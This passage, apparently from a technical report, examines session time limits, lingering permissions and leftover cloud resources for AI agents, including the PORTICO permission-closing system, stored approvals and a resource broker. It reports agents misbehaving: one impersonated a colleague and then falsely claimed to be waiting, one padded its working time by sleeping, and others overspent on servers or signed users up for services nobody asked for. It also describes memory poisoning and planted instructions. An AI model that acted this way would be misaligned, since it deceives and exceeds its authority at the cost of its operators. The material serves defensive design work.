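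A late deadline may also miss the error. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that the original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom appeared after a further 67% of the run at the median. In 72% of the runs, the agents had evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model, Claude, made these annotations, and most of the runs were short, with a median of 9 or 33 steps depending on the type of team. Still, the results suggest that agents often don't recover from an early mistake by themselves, so an outside check partway through could be valuable. Restarting the agent from an earlier state would alone have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs.

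Session length is often a poor measure of risk. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and included 98 actions, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. A ten-minute limit would have shortened the waiting but probably wouldn't have prevented the damage. Limiting particular actions addresses such risks better than limiting time.

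**Falling attention.** The best evidence on supervision comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Newer users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. In separate data on requests that customers' software sends to Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

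Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so the pattern may not mean that their attention declined. (A turn is everything the agent does between a user's message and the point where it stops.) Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change of method, from approving every step to watching and intervening. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, also shows stable rates of interruption and objection from January to September 2026. All of these figures compare users, tasks or months, not the first hour of a session with the third, which is what the premise is about. Attention probably falls over three hours, but the size of the effect is unknown.

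At each step, the model receives the conversation so far as input, so a hostile email the agent reads at 14:20 is normally still part of its input at 15:50. Errors persist in the same way. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models received a task's requirements bit by bit over a conversation. Performance fell by 39% on average across six kinds of task, and the researchers attributed this partly to the models' reliance on their earlier mistaken answers.

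Meanwhile, the agent follows its original instructions less closely. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies of this, including one by Li and colleagues that found significant drift from the instructions within eight rounds of conversation. A planted instruction might fade too, but an attacker may need it to work only once, whereas the company needs the agent to follow the rule about the old database until the session ends.

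When the conversation in a long session grows too large for the model, the agent's software shortens it, a step known as context compaction. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that compaction can erase constraints without anyone noticing. It also reports a test suggesting that length doesn't explain every failure. Agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, and every model had some runs that went badly wrong, but these failures had no clear connection with how full the model's input was.

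Ending a session removes the hostile email only if the agent starts the next session with nothing carried over. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that much reasoning about agent safety assumes a reset between tasks, and that persistent memory makes that assumption false. An attacker can plant a false memory during one ordinary interaction, and the agent may act on it long after that session has ended. Deleting the agent's own memory may not be enough. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a public investigation of agents that used public wikis to pass information from one run to another. Those agents are believed to be from internal OpenAI runs.

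A complete reset also has a drawback, because the next session needs a record of what the last one did. If the company ends the session at 15:00 with the copy half done, the agent must be told in the new session which rows are finished, why some were skipped, and what it must not touch. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which agents drift from a goal. The goal may still be in the input while the model loses track of what it refers to, or it may be missing from later inputs altogether, which can happen even when every input is short. More frequent sessions shouldn't fix the second kind, and each handover is another chance to lose the goal. A detailed handover note reduces this danger but may copy the attacker's instruction into the new session.

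The argument is therefore strongest for sessions that follow task boundaries, with a short handover that a person or a separate program checks. A limit in hours is still a simple backup for stopping an agent that is stuck or has kept going after the work is done. A limit on dangerous actions might not catch either problem.

### How long agents run

Most unattended runs are short. In Anthropic's data, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. The corresponding figure in *SWE-chat* was 55 minutes for January to September 2026. Turn length is an imperfect measure of independence, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

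Whole sessions are longer and vary much more. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, from the first week of June 2026.

| | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 63 seconds | 392 seconds | 396 seconds |
| Session | 4.2 minutes | 177.8 minutes | 62.6 minutes |

A session here includes time the agent spends waiting for its user. Three quarters of sessions lasted less than 40 minutes, and a two-hour limit would have interrupted between a tenth and a quarter of all sessions. Compaction occurred in only 7.8% of sessions, but those sessions were so large that it affected 44% of all tokens. The problems of long conversations therefore affect much of the work, even though they arise in few sessions. The data cover only coding in the United States, and an agent that moves databases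 may behave differently.

Telling an agent how long to work may not be enough to limit a run. In a related test, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave three agents 222 tasks, each at three requested durations, and asked them to work for the full period. Requests ranged from 75 seconds to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the researchers asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long. Astra managed 12.1 times, but it sometimes met the requested time partly by waiting. In 14 of 158 reviewed runs, it appeared to finish and then slept.

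Language models have no internal clock and have to infer the time from their input or look it up with a tool. In this experiment, between 34% and 48% of each agent's runs went more than 5% over the period they were meant to fill. The agents weren't told to stop by a deadline, so running over isn't quite the same as missing one. A prompt instruction such as "stop at 16:00" is a time bound only if something outside the agent enforces it.

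### The limits that platforms set

Amazon's AgentCore sets separate limits for different things, several of which it calls sessions. In AWS's documentation, *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* covers the machine an agent runs on, *Session management* covers the web browser an agent can use as a tool, and *SessionConfig* covers when a session counts as complete so that the customer can evaluate it.

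| What the limit applies to | Idle limit | Total limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's machine, standard type | 15 minutes by default | 8 hours by default, which is also the maximum |
| Agent's machine, long-running type | 15 minutes by default | 8 hours by default, up to 14 days |
| Browser session | Not specified | Up to 8 hours |
| Session for evaluation | 15 minutes by default, up to 24 hours | None |
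| Policy session | 24 hours | None |

AWS also limits single requests to 15 minutes, streaming connections to an hour and background jobs to eight hours. Tarre (2026), in *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents*, reported that AWS added the 14-day option in August, along with the ability to suspend a session and restart it later.

These limits mostly exist to save computing resources and should not be treated as limits on permission. If the company sets a two-hour lifetime for the agent's machine, the machine stops at about 16:00. But AWS lets the session resume on a new machine with a new two-hour timer, so the session may continue for days.

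Other designs limit a session by how long the agent has permission to act. AEGIS recommends at most 24 hours for a session unless the organisation adds other safeguards, and one to four hours for agents in safety-critical work. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) sets two time limits on the key that an agent uses to log in to a website. The first runs from when the user delegates the access and sets a final deadline, and the second runs from when the agent first uses the key. A highly trusted agent gets 24 hours from delegation and two hours from first use, a moderately trusted one gets 12 hours and one hour, and the least trusted gets six hours and five minutes. If the company issued a high-trust key at 14:00 on Monday and the agent first used it at 13:30 on Tuesday, the agent would have only half an hour before the final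 deadline.

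## Permissions that stay open after the step that needed them

A lingering permission is one that the agent can still use after the step or purpose that justified it has ended. Even a well-written policy produces many of them. Of the six permissions in the company's policy, for example, the agent might need two, reading the old table and writing to the new one, until the comparison succeeds at 15:10. It might need the other four (to create a server, a database account, a scheduled job and a sub-agent) for ten minutes each. Counting each permission separately, the company grants 720 minutes of permission over a two-hour session, but the work would need only 180, so three quarters of the granted time is unnecessary.

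A narrower scope wouldn't help, because the job needs all six permissions. A better session limit would help only somewhat. If the session ended at exactly 15:10, the company would grant 420 minutes of access, and 240 of those would still be idle. To do better, it has to end each permission when the step that needs it is done.

Ding and colleagues found that only 72 of the 435 works in their survey of persistent agents deal with authority. The mechanisms in those works can grant and check a permission, but almost none can withdraw it while the agent is working, let it expire, or establish afterwards whether it was still current when the agent used it.

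### PORTICO and the timeout task

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system for coding agents that closes permissions step by step. PORTICO sits between the language model and its tools and decides which calls can run. It treats everything the model writes as a request from an untrusted party.

In PORTICO, somebody writes a task contract before the work starts that lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may never use, what it may request later, and which events end those later grants. PORTICO combines the contract with a catalogue that maps each tool call to the resources and effects it involves, since one shell command might read a file, overwrite another and contact a website.

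The main example is a small programming job in which the agent has to carry an optional timeout setting (a limit on how long a program waits) from `api.py` into `serialization.py`. The contract gives the agent access to `api.py` immediately and lets it request access to `serialization.py`. It forbids access to a file of packaging notes, which looks relevant to the task but isn't.

| Step | What the agent does | What PORTICO does |
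|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts the task | Offers `api.py`, its test file and the test command |
| 1 | Tries to read the packaging notes | Denies the call |
| 2 | Requests access to `serialization.py` | Grants it and issues handles for the next turn |
| 3 | Reads and edits the file through the handles | Allows both calls |
| 4 | Runs the tests, which pass | Closes the grant and removes the handles |
| 5 | Tries an old handle again | Denies the call, because the grant has closed |
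| 6 | Tries the packaging notes again | Denies the call, as before |

The request in step 2 only checks whether the contract has a rule for this file at this point in the task, without reading the file. If there is a rule, PORTICO issues a handle, an opaque reference that works for one resource, one kind of operation and one grant. After step 4, the agent still has the name `serialization.py`, but it can't use the name to open the file, because the tools accept only handles that PORTICO recognises as live.

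Santos-Grueiro writes a usable permission as a pair, *α = (β, κ)*. Here *β* describes the operation, such as editing `serialization.py` for this task, and *κ* identifies the particular grant and its handle. If *V_t* is the set of permissions the agent can use at turn *t*, and *c* is the first turn after PORTICO has registered the closing event, then closure requires

**α ∉ V_t for every t ≥ c**

The old pair never works again. If the agent needs the file later, PORTICO can issue a new pair with the same *β* and a different *κ*, but only after a new event from a trusted source, such as a new phase of the work or a person's approval. This lets *G*, the set of permissions the agent holds, shrink along with *N(t)*, the set it needs for the remaining work.

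### Why the agent's word doesn't count

In the timeout contract, the grant can close when the tests pass, when the software coordinating the workflow reports a subgoal complete, or when the current phase ends. An authenticated person can also revoke it. PORTICO trusts the test result because it started the test process itself. If the model writes that the subgoal is complete, PORTICO logs the sentence as untrusted text and does not close or extend any grant.

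An agent is barred from closing its own grant as well as extending it, because closing one can lead to new access. The end of one step is often the start of the next, and PORTICO accepts a new phase or subgoal as grounds for a fresh grant. If the agent could decide when a step was over, it could declare the copying finished and qualify for whatever permissions come after copying. It could also keep its current access by never sending the closing signal.

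An agent still has some influence over trusted events. It edits the code that the tests check, so it can keep a grant open by leaving the code broken, whether on purpose or through incompetence. None of PORTICO's closing events is a deadline, so a stuck agent could keep access to the file until the phase or the whole run ends.

Claude Code has a similar rule for restrictions. In its auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic, if the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewing model blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction in a later message, even if Claude judges that the condition has been met. This rule is weaker than PORTICO's because the restriction exists only in the conversation and can disappear when the software compacts a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs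 a guarantee.

### Tests with and without closure

To isolate the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that gave the agent the same initial permissions and the same grants at the same turns but never revoked them.

| Test | PORTICO | Same grants, never revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Later attempts to reread a closed resource that succeeded | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
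| Scripted writes through an old handle that succeeded | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Live model's actions through an old handle that succeeded | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In the live test, the model used a handle once for legitimate work and then received a malicious instruction to use it again after closure. The cases covered file changes, changes to a code repository's settings or hooks, and network requests.

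The results differ so sharply because the comparison system cannot refuse an old permission. They confirm that PORTICO works as designed and that closing the permission caused no problems in the ten completed tasks. They don't measure how often an agent would misuse an old permission in practice, and Santos-Grueiro warns against reading the live tests as estimates of that. In a single run of each of 14 tasks from real Python projects such as Flask and Requests, every system completed every task without a forbidden action, even the one that gave the agent full access. The lingering permissions did no harm in those runs.

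Another experiment tested whether it helps to hide unavailable permissions from the model as well as reject their use. It compared PORTICO with a broad interface that showed the model many more options but enforced the same rules when it tried to act. Neither version let a forbidden action through in 20 runs. The model made 67 proposals that had to be blocked under PORTICO and 84 under the broad interface, which fits the idea that a model keeps planning around whatever it can see. However, the agent completed its task in only 5 of 20 runs under either interface, so these were far from normal working conditions. A second check, on eight other tasks, went the other way, with 48 blocked proposals under PORTICO and 39 under the broad interface. The case for hiding options is therefore weak so far, whereas rejecting old handles worked in every test.

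Most of the results come from one model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, and many runs repeat the same task at the same settings. Santos-Grueiro treats the repeats as checks of reproducibility, so ten rejections from repeated runs are weaker evidence than ten from separate tasks. A smaller experiment ran three tasks on each of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. None of them broke the contract under PORTICO. GPT-5.5 and Claude completed all three tasks. Gemini completed only one, but it did no better when the system never revoked its permissions. With full access, GPT-5.5 completed all three tasks but went outside the scope in two.

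In a set of 185 coding runs, the agent finished 161 (87%) under PORTICO and 180 (97%) under a fixed list of allowed resources. When PORTICO granted just the initial permissions, with no way to request more, the agent finished only 21%, so the request procedure recovers most of the runs that a narrow start would lose. Revoking permissions reduced completion more in an additional set of tests on real projects, where PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 cases and the system that never revoked succeeded in all 42. In the failed cases, some contracts closed a grant too early, some had no way to reopen it, and sometimes the agent never asked for a new one.

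Losing a quarter of the work is a serious drawback. But when a grant closes too early, somebody will notice the unfinished task, whereas a grant that never closes may go unnoticed until something uses it.

In 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources, agents with full access broke the contract in every run, agents with a fixed list of allowed resources did so in 82% of runs, and agents under PORTICO never did. PORTICO used the same contract to decide what to block as the scorer used to identify violations, so this result shows that PORTICO enforced the contract but not whether the contract was a good one. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately put the wrong file on the list of things the agent could request, PORTICO granted it. The tests of closure are more independent because what counted as reuse was defined in separate scoring files that PORTICO never read.

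All of this works only if every call passes through PORTICO, so PORTICO, like Amazon's gateway, couldn't stop the temporary server from writing with its own password. For a call already under way at closure, PORTICO would need to check the handle again just before the call takes effect. Closure also doesn't erase what the agent has already read. Santos-Grueiro tested only coding tools and lists databases among the systems still untested.

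### "Don't ask again"

Many lingering permissions begin when a coding agent asks to run a command and the user, tired of being interrupted, picks the option that stops it from asking again. This stored approval removes a person's check rather than creating a credential, and the agent may still face other limits. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, for example, explains that approving a command in the VS Code editor doesn't change which files the command can reach from its sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in. But if a person's approval was the main safeguard, the agent now has a standing permission.

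How long a "don't ask again" approval lasts depends on the product and the kind of action. In Claude Code, approvals of shell commands are permanent for a project, while approvals of file edits end with the session. Shell approvals last longer even though a shell command can edit files and do much more. However, the saved rule covers only the command named in the prompt, and Claude Code doesn't offer to save a rule when the prompt can't show everything the rule would allow.

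The other main products also save approvals, as GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, OpenAI's *Rules* and Google's *Policy engine* describe.

| Coding agent | What the user can approve indefinitely | Where the approval then applies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Shell commands, websites | Every later session in the same repository |
| Copilot in VS Code | Commands, websites, files | Later sessions on the same host, even after a restart |
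| Copilot on the command line | Commands, file changes, external tools | The same repository or directory |
| Copilot on the command line | Websites | All the user's sessions |
| Codex | Commands, by their opening words | The user's future runs |
| Gemini CLI | Tools | Future sessions in the same approval mode or a more permissive one |

None of these approvals has an expiry date. Codex and Gemini CLI store them as rules, and neither rule format has an expiry field. A user who wants an approval to lapse after a week has to remember to delete it.

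Even the shorter approvals vary in length, because products define a session differently. Suppose an employee approves a command "for this session" on Monday, closes the program and resumes the session on Tuesday. In VS Code, the approval still works, and only a new session starts without it. In Copilot's command-line version, the user has to approve the command again. The command-line approval also lets the agent use the tool in any way it chooses, so a user who allows the deletion of one file for the rest of the session also allows the deletion of others.

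Withdrawing an approval can be harder than giving it. Microsoft notes that VS Code's "Reset Tool Confirmations" command, despite its name, keeps the saved rules for terminal commands and any approvals stored on the agent's host. If the user chose "Always Allow" for a terminal command on a remote machine, they can't remove that approval through the local list of approvals. Deleting a rule may also have no effect, because another approval or a built-in default covers the same command. GitHub's more thorough reset command revokes the session's approvals and deletes the saved ones for the current location, but the user has to edit a file to remove those for other projects.

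Two products make stored approvals depend on the current mode. Claude Code suspends its broadest rules, such as permission to run any Python program, when a user enters auto mode and restores them when the user leaves. In Gemini CLI, an approval from the ordinary mode doesn't carry over to the stricter planning mode. Like a time-of-day window, these conditions block the permission in some circumstances but don't end it.

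GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions*, a plan for the company's own coding agent, makes a reasonable argument for keeping approvals after a session ends. It says that developers lose all their decisions at that point, and calls this "unnecessary friction" with no security benefit for tools that the user has already deliberately chosen to trust. This is surely right for a developer who approves the same harmless command every morning, since people soon stop thinking about a prompt they always answer the same way. GitLab has since paused the work.

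The argument is weaker when the approved command stays the same but its effect changes. `npm test` runs whatever test script the project has at the time, so an approval given today may cover a different script next month. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that stored approvals can outlast the circumstances that justified them and make later attacks on coding agents more likely to succeed. An approval that lapsed after a month, or when the project's scripts changed, would keep most of the convenience.

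### Ending on a clock or on an event

Surapani and colleagues point out that a token with a deadline can stay valid after its task is finished or expire in the middle of it. Ending the token on a closing event instead avoids both problems, but that event may never occur.

Let *n* be the time when the agent no longer needs a permission, *c* the time when the checker registers the closing event, and *e* the deadline. When the work finishes in time, the permission lingers for

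- *e − n* with a deadline alone,
- *c − n* with an event alone, and
- *min(c, e) − n* with both.

Take the permission to create a server, with a deadline of 14:30 and a report from the cloud account as the closing event.

| | Server ready at 14:10, report at 14:11 | Server ready at 14:10, report lost | Server ready only at 14:40, after failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline only | Lingers for 20 minutes | Lingers for 20 minutes | Cuts off the work at 14:30 |
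| Event only | Lingers for 1 minute | Never ends | Lingers for 1 minute |
| Both | Lingers for 1 minute | Lingers for 20 minutes | Cuts off the work at 14:30 |

The combination is best in the first two cases, but it can still interrupt legitimate work. The company can reduce that risk by choosing a later deadline. If only the deadline ends the permission, a later one leaves the permission open longer on every run, but if an event can also end it, the extra time matters only when the event goes missing. An event is useful even to a company that trusts deadlines, because it makes a later deadline less risky.

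**Who writes the contract?** A deadline requires one number from somebody who knows roughly how long the job takes. Closing on events requires a list of the steps, the permission each one needs, and a signal from outside the agent that the step is over. For the database move, the list might look like this:

| Permission | Closing event | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Create a server | The server is running | Cloud account |
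| Create a database account | The account exists | New database |
| Create a scheduled job | The job is on the schedule | Job scheduler |
| Start a sub-agent | The sub-agent has started | Program that runs the agents |
| Read the old table, write to the new one | The two tables match | A comparison program that the agent doesn't control |

The last row would change the original plan, in which the sub-agent made the comparison. A sub-agent is too close to the agent to be a trusted source.

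The harder problem is that nobody at the company had listed these steps on Monday. If the contract doesn't mention a scheduled job, PORTICO will deny the agent's request for one, however sensible it is. The agent can't write the contract itself, for the same reason that it can't close its own grants. Somebody has to foresee the need or be available to approve it, and people who have to approve frequent requests become less attentive.

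Templates could spread the effort over many jobs. Santos-Grueiro found that eight templates covered all 70 tasks in the test collection. In a separate held-out test, templates reproduced the structure of 35 of 36 contracts. But the held-out tasks came from the same collection, and a company's jobs are probably more varied. The study didn't measure how long a contract takes to write or review, or whether two people would write the same one for the same job. Without those measurements, it's hard to say whether event-based closing is worth the effort for ordinary work.

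A platform can avoid the problem when every task has the same structure. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how the cloud version of Codex divides each task into a setup phase and an agent phase. During setup, the machine can use the network and the customer's secrets to install software. The platform removes the secrets before the agent starts. Nobody has to write a contract for each task, and the agent can't delay the removal because it isn't running yet.

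The company could borrow this arrangement by having an ordinary script create the server and the database account at 14:00, before it starts the agent, so that the agent never holds permission to create either. This works only for needs that somebody foresaw. If the copy ran out of disk space, for example, it would have to wait for a person. For a one-off job, it probably makes sense to write closing events for the few permissions that could do the most damage, such as writing to the customer table, and to give the others a deadline. A company that moves a table every week has more reason to write closing events for every permission, since it can reuse the list.

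## Servers, keys and scheduled jobs that agents leave behind

If the company ends the agent's permission to create servers at 14:11, the agent can't create another, but the first keeps running. The password, the nightly copy job and the sub-agent also remain after the agent loses the permissions it used to create them. Any of these that still exist when the move is over are leftover resources, meaning things an agent created or acquired that remain after the task has ended.

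### What a leftover can still do

A server that an agent leaves behind costs money for every hour it runs, whether or not it is useful. A leftover password, key or account gives access to anyone who has it. Leftover scheduled jobs, sub-agents and webhooks (standing instructions that make one service call another when a certain event happens) run with nobody present.

All four things the agent left behind on Monday complied with the company's policy when the agent created them. On Tuesday the company is still paying for the server, anyone with the password can change customer records, and the nightly job and the sub-agent can change them with nobody watching.

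One leftover can make another worse. The temporary server stores the database password, so an intruder who breaks into it can also read the customer table. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its servers and spent $14,000 on AI models in one day. The agency's staff had used those keys for a chatbot experiment. No agent had created them, but keys that an agent leaves behind can be stolen and used in the same way.

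People may not know what an agent has left behind. Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, describes how Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his own machine. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested, and he wasn't sure what else it had touched. Ding and colleagues extend the concern to commitments outside any cloud account, such as a half-finished purchase or a calendar reminder, and argue that these should remain traceable to the record that authorised them.

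### The DN42 incident

In May 2026 an agent ran up an AWS bill of $6,531.30 in about a day, mostly through choices of its own. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) gives a first-hand account. DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise with the technology that runs the internet's backbones. On 9 May an account named JertLinc3522 posted on the project's site, describing itself as "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted an index of the network. It asked an administrator to do the registration because its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories. It also gave a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire. The members told it to read the registration guide.

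The operator had therefore put one limit on the agent's scope and one on its time, but neither restricted the servers it could create. According to InfoQ, the agent had full access to AWS. It decided the scan required five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers, which spread traffic over several machines, and small programs that AWS runs on demand. It then applied its deployment template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole set. Members of the community estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. Lan Tian writes only that the agent "tried to join" the network, so the scan apparently never began.

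The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours, and AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The Context's *Three agent mishaps, one root cause* (2026) notes that Lan Tian has conceded that "bankrupted" was an exaggeration, and that some readers suspect an impostor wrote the operator's later messages. The cost, the server type and the number of servers all come from the agent's own statements, so the exact figures may be wrong. Still, anyone with full access to an AWS account can create large servers, and they run until someone stops them.

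If spending was even, it came to about $272 an hour, and a two-hour lease on the servers and everything created with them would have left a bill of about $544. This assumes the agent didn't replace anything when the leases lapsed, but the real agent kept creating copies, so the table adds a limit on how long the agent may create things. The middle column assumes the agent created everything at the start and replaced whatever lapsed until it reached that limit. The last column assumes it added copies at a steady rate all day, so its hourly spending kept rising.

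| Limit | Bill with even spending | Bill with steadily rising spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6,531 | $6,531 |
| Two hours to create things, no lease on them | $6,531 | $1,043 |
| Two-hour lease on each thing, no limit on creating more | $6,531 | $1,043 |
| Both | $544 | $91 |

With only one of the two limits, the bill is still at least $1,000. The limit on creation leaves existing servers running, and the lease doesn't stop the agent from replacing servers that expire.

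The AWS key's expiry wouldn't have helped much. At $272 an hour, a full week would have cost about $45,700. The servers would also have kept running after the key expired, because AWS checks a key when someone makes a request, and a server doesn't need to make requests to keep running.

A spending alert would also have been late. InfoQ explains that AWS's billing data, which its budget controls use, can lag by 24 hours, while its activity log records a new server within minutes. Companies should therefore set alerts for new servers, and block large server types in accounts that agents use. Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill* reports that AWS has since announced budgets for AI spending and a cost estimate for each agent. These should at least make it easier to tell which agent caused a charge.

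### Why stopping the agent doesn't clean up

An agent told to delete everything it created before its access ends may run out of time. Suppose its access ends at 16:00 and the copy runs late, finishing at 15:58. The agent removes the nightly job, but when it asks the cloud account to delete the server at 16:01, the request fails because its access has ended. The server and the password remain, and the only convenient list of what the agent created is in a conversation that nobody plans to read.

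Another gap in the company's policy is that it lets the agent create a server, a database account and a scheduled job but doesn't mention deleting them. The agent therefore couldn't have cleaned up even if it had finished early. Leaving out deletion probably looked prudent, since deletion can do a lot of damage.

The company could let the agent's permission to delete things last longer than its permission to create them. For example, the agent might be able to create things until 15:00 and delete what it created until 17:00. This helps if the agent is running late, but not if it has crashed. Nor does it help if the company stopped the agent because it was following an attacker's instructions, since nobody should then trust it to find and remove everything it made. Because of these two cases, the company needs a clean-up process that works without the agent.

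Whoever cleans up should stop the agent and the sub-agent first, then remove the scheduled jobs, then revoke the credentials, and delete the servers and their disks last, so that nothing can create more of them during the cleanup. If the DN42 operator had deleted the servers while the agent was still applying its template, the agent would have created new ones.

### An end date on the resource itself

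The company can put a lease on each resource instead of relying on the agent's deadline. A permission is easy to end this way because nothing has to happen at the deadline. When the next request arrives, the database compares the time with the end date and refuses the request. A server is harder to end because it makes no requests that could be refused. Some program has to shut it down at 16:00, and if that program has crashed, the server keeps running.

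Passwords and scheduled jobs behave more like permissions. A database can reject an expired password at login, and a scheduler can check an end date before each run. Where a system offers a field for an expiry date, the agent or the company should fill it in when creating the password or job, since this requires no extra tooling.

A fixed end date is hard to choose for the nightly job. The company wants the copy to run only while the website still uses the old database, and nobody knows on Monday afternoon exactly when that will change. A lease suits this job better. The scheduler could run each night's copy only if a person, or a program outside the agent, has confirmed that day that the old database is still in use. Without a confirmation on Monday, that night's copy doesn't run, so it can't overwrite newer addresses.

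A server can run its own timer to shut itself down at a set time, such as 16:00. But anyone who controls the server, including the agent, can cancel the timer. Shutting down a server also leaves its disk in place. Control Cloud points out that AWS's latest billing changes don't change the charges for disks that aren't attached to a server or for existing snapshots (saved copies of a disk). A lease on the server therefore has to cover disks and snapshots as well.

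### Creating things only through a broker

Leases work only if every resource gets one. To ensure this, the company can give the agent no cloud credentials at all and make it ask a broker, a program that creates resources on its behalf. When the agent asks for a server, the broker

1. saves a record with the purpose, the end date and the name of a responsible employee,
2. asks the cloud provider to create the server,
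3. adds the provider's identifier to the record, and
4. lets the agent use the server but not change the record.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a broker that saves a record of each server before creating it. If the broker created the server first and crashed before saving the record, the server would exist with no owner and no end date. Saving the record first means that a crash leaves, at worst, a record of a server that doesn't exist. The broker also treats a timeout from the provider as an unknown result rather than a failure, because the server may still appear later.

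The record should name a person as the owner. In 2023, Miroslav wrote to a colleague on a mailing list of the Fedora Linux project about a server in the project's AWS account. The only clue to the server's owner was the colleague's login key on the machine. Miroslav asked the colleague to add an owner tag, or to delete the server if nobody needed it. A login key on an agent's server might lead to an agent that no longer exists.

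If the temporary server has its own cloud identity, software on it can start more servers without asking the broker, which can then miss them. AWS treats launching a server and giving it an identity as separate permissions, as Zhu and Wang note, so a company can allow the launch and withhold the identity. Other companies' systems are harder to cover. An agent with a web browser and an email address can open an account almost anywhere, and a broker for cloud servers would have no record of it.

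### Deciding whether the agent may use what it got

A broker's record shows who is responsible for a resource and when it should end, but not what the resource can do, which may differ from what the company approved. Zhu and Wang give the example of a task with permission to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only server. The price, order and receipt are all correct, so every check on the purchase passes, but the server comes with an administrator's credential and can reach outside networks.

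Zhu and Wang prove that no rule can reliably catch this from the transaction alone. If two identical orders can deliver different powers, and the company would accept only one of them, a rule that sees just the order and the receipt has to treat both in the same way. They therefore propose a separate decision after the resource arrives. Their procedure has six steps:

1. **Propose.** The system checks that the agent may ask for this kind of resource.
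2. **Reserve.** It sets aside the money or quota.
3. **Dispatch.** It sends the order to the provider.
4. **Quarantine.** It holds whatever comes back where the agent can't use it.
5. **Resolve.** It asks the provider what the resource can actually do. If the answer is incomplete, it assumes the most powerful possibility, or refuses if it can't put a limit on that.
6. **Activate.** It decides whether the agent may have these powers in addition to those it already holds.

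After activation, the agent receives a handle, much like those in PORTICO, and never sees the underlying password. Each use of the handle goes through a second broker, which checks that the resource and the original grant are both still current.

For the database move, this would make the password usable only while Monday's grant lasts. The new database might accept the password forever, but only the broker has it, and the broker stops using it when the grant ends. The same applies to anything the agent acquired using that password.

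The decision in the last step can depend on combinations. For example, a company could let an agent have access to sensitive data or permission to publish outside the company, but not both. It could also allow only one sub-agent at a time. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that signs up four workers under four names. A budget can't stop this because the workers cost nothing, but a limit of one sub-agent can. The system also adds up everything under the same issuer, controller and policy version, so a new grant doesn't reset the count the way a new session ID does in Amazon's product.

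The design tracks money and access separately. A service's key may still work after the company cancels the service and gets a refund, so the refund alone doesn't free a place under the limit. To end access, the system first "fences" the resource, which blocks further use of it and of anything that depends on it. Destroying the resource is a separate step, which the system records only when evidence from the provider shows that nobody can use it any more. The company needs both steps because a fenced server can still be running and costing money.

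In tests, the system's rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang also connected the system to Docker, which runs software in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised request to start a container. Zhu and Wang chose the cases themselves, so the tests show that the rules catch the problems they anticipated. Their safety proofs depend on eleven assumptions, including complete mediation (no action bypasses the system's checks) and trustworthy information from the provider.

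In the database move, the temporary server writes straight to the new database. Complete mediation would require the company to send every write through the broker, which could slow down a large copy. The company would have to route the nightly job through the broker too. Zhu and Wang exclude any system that lets the raw credential reach the agent and offers no way to put a gateway in front of it. They also audited 32 items from five outside sources and found that no single item supplied all the information that activation requires. A company that wanted this system today would have to write much of the connecting software.

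### Automatic deletion and who carries it out

Even a good broker needs something that removes resources when their leases end. Cloud providers let customers tag resources with labels such as `owner` or `expires`. A clean-up program can run every hour, list everything in the account, and delete whatever has passed its end date.

A resource then exists for at most

**L + s + d**

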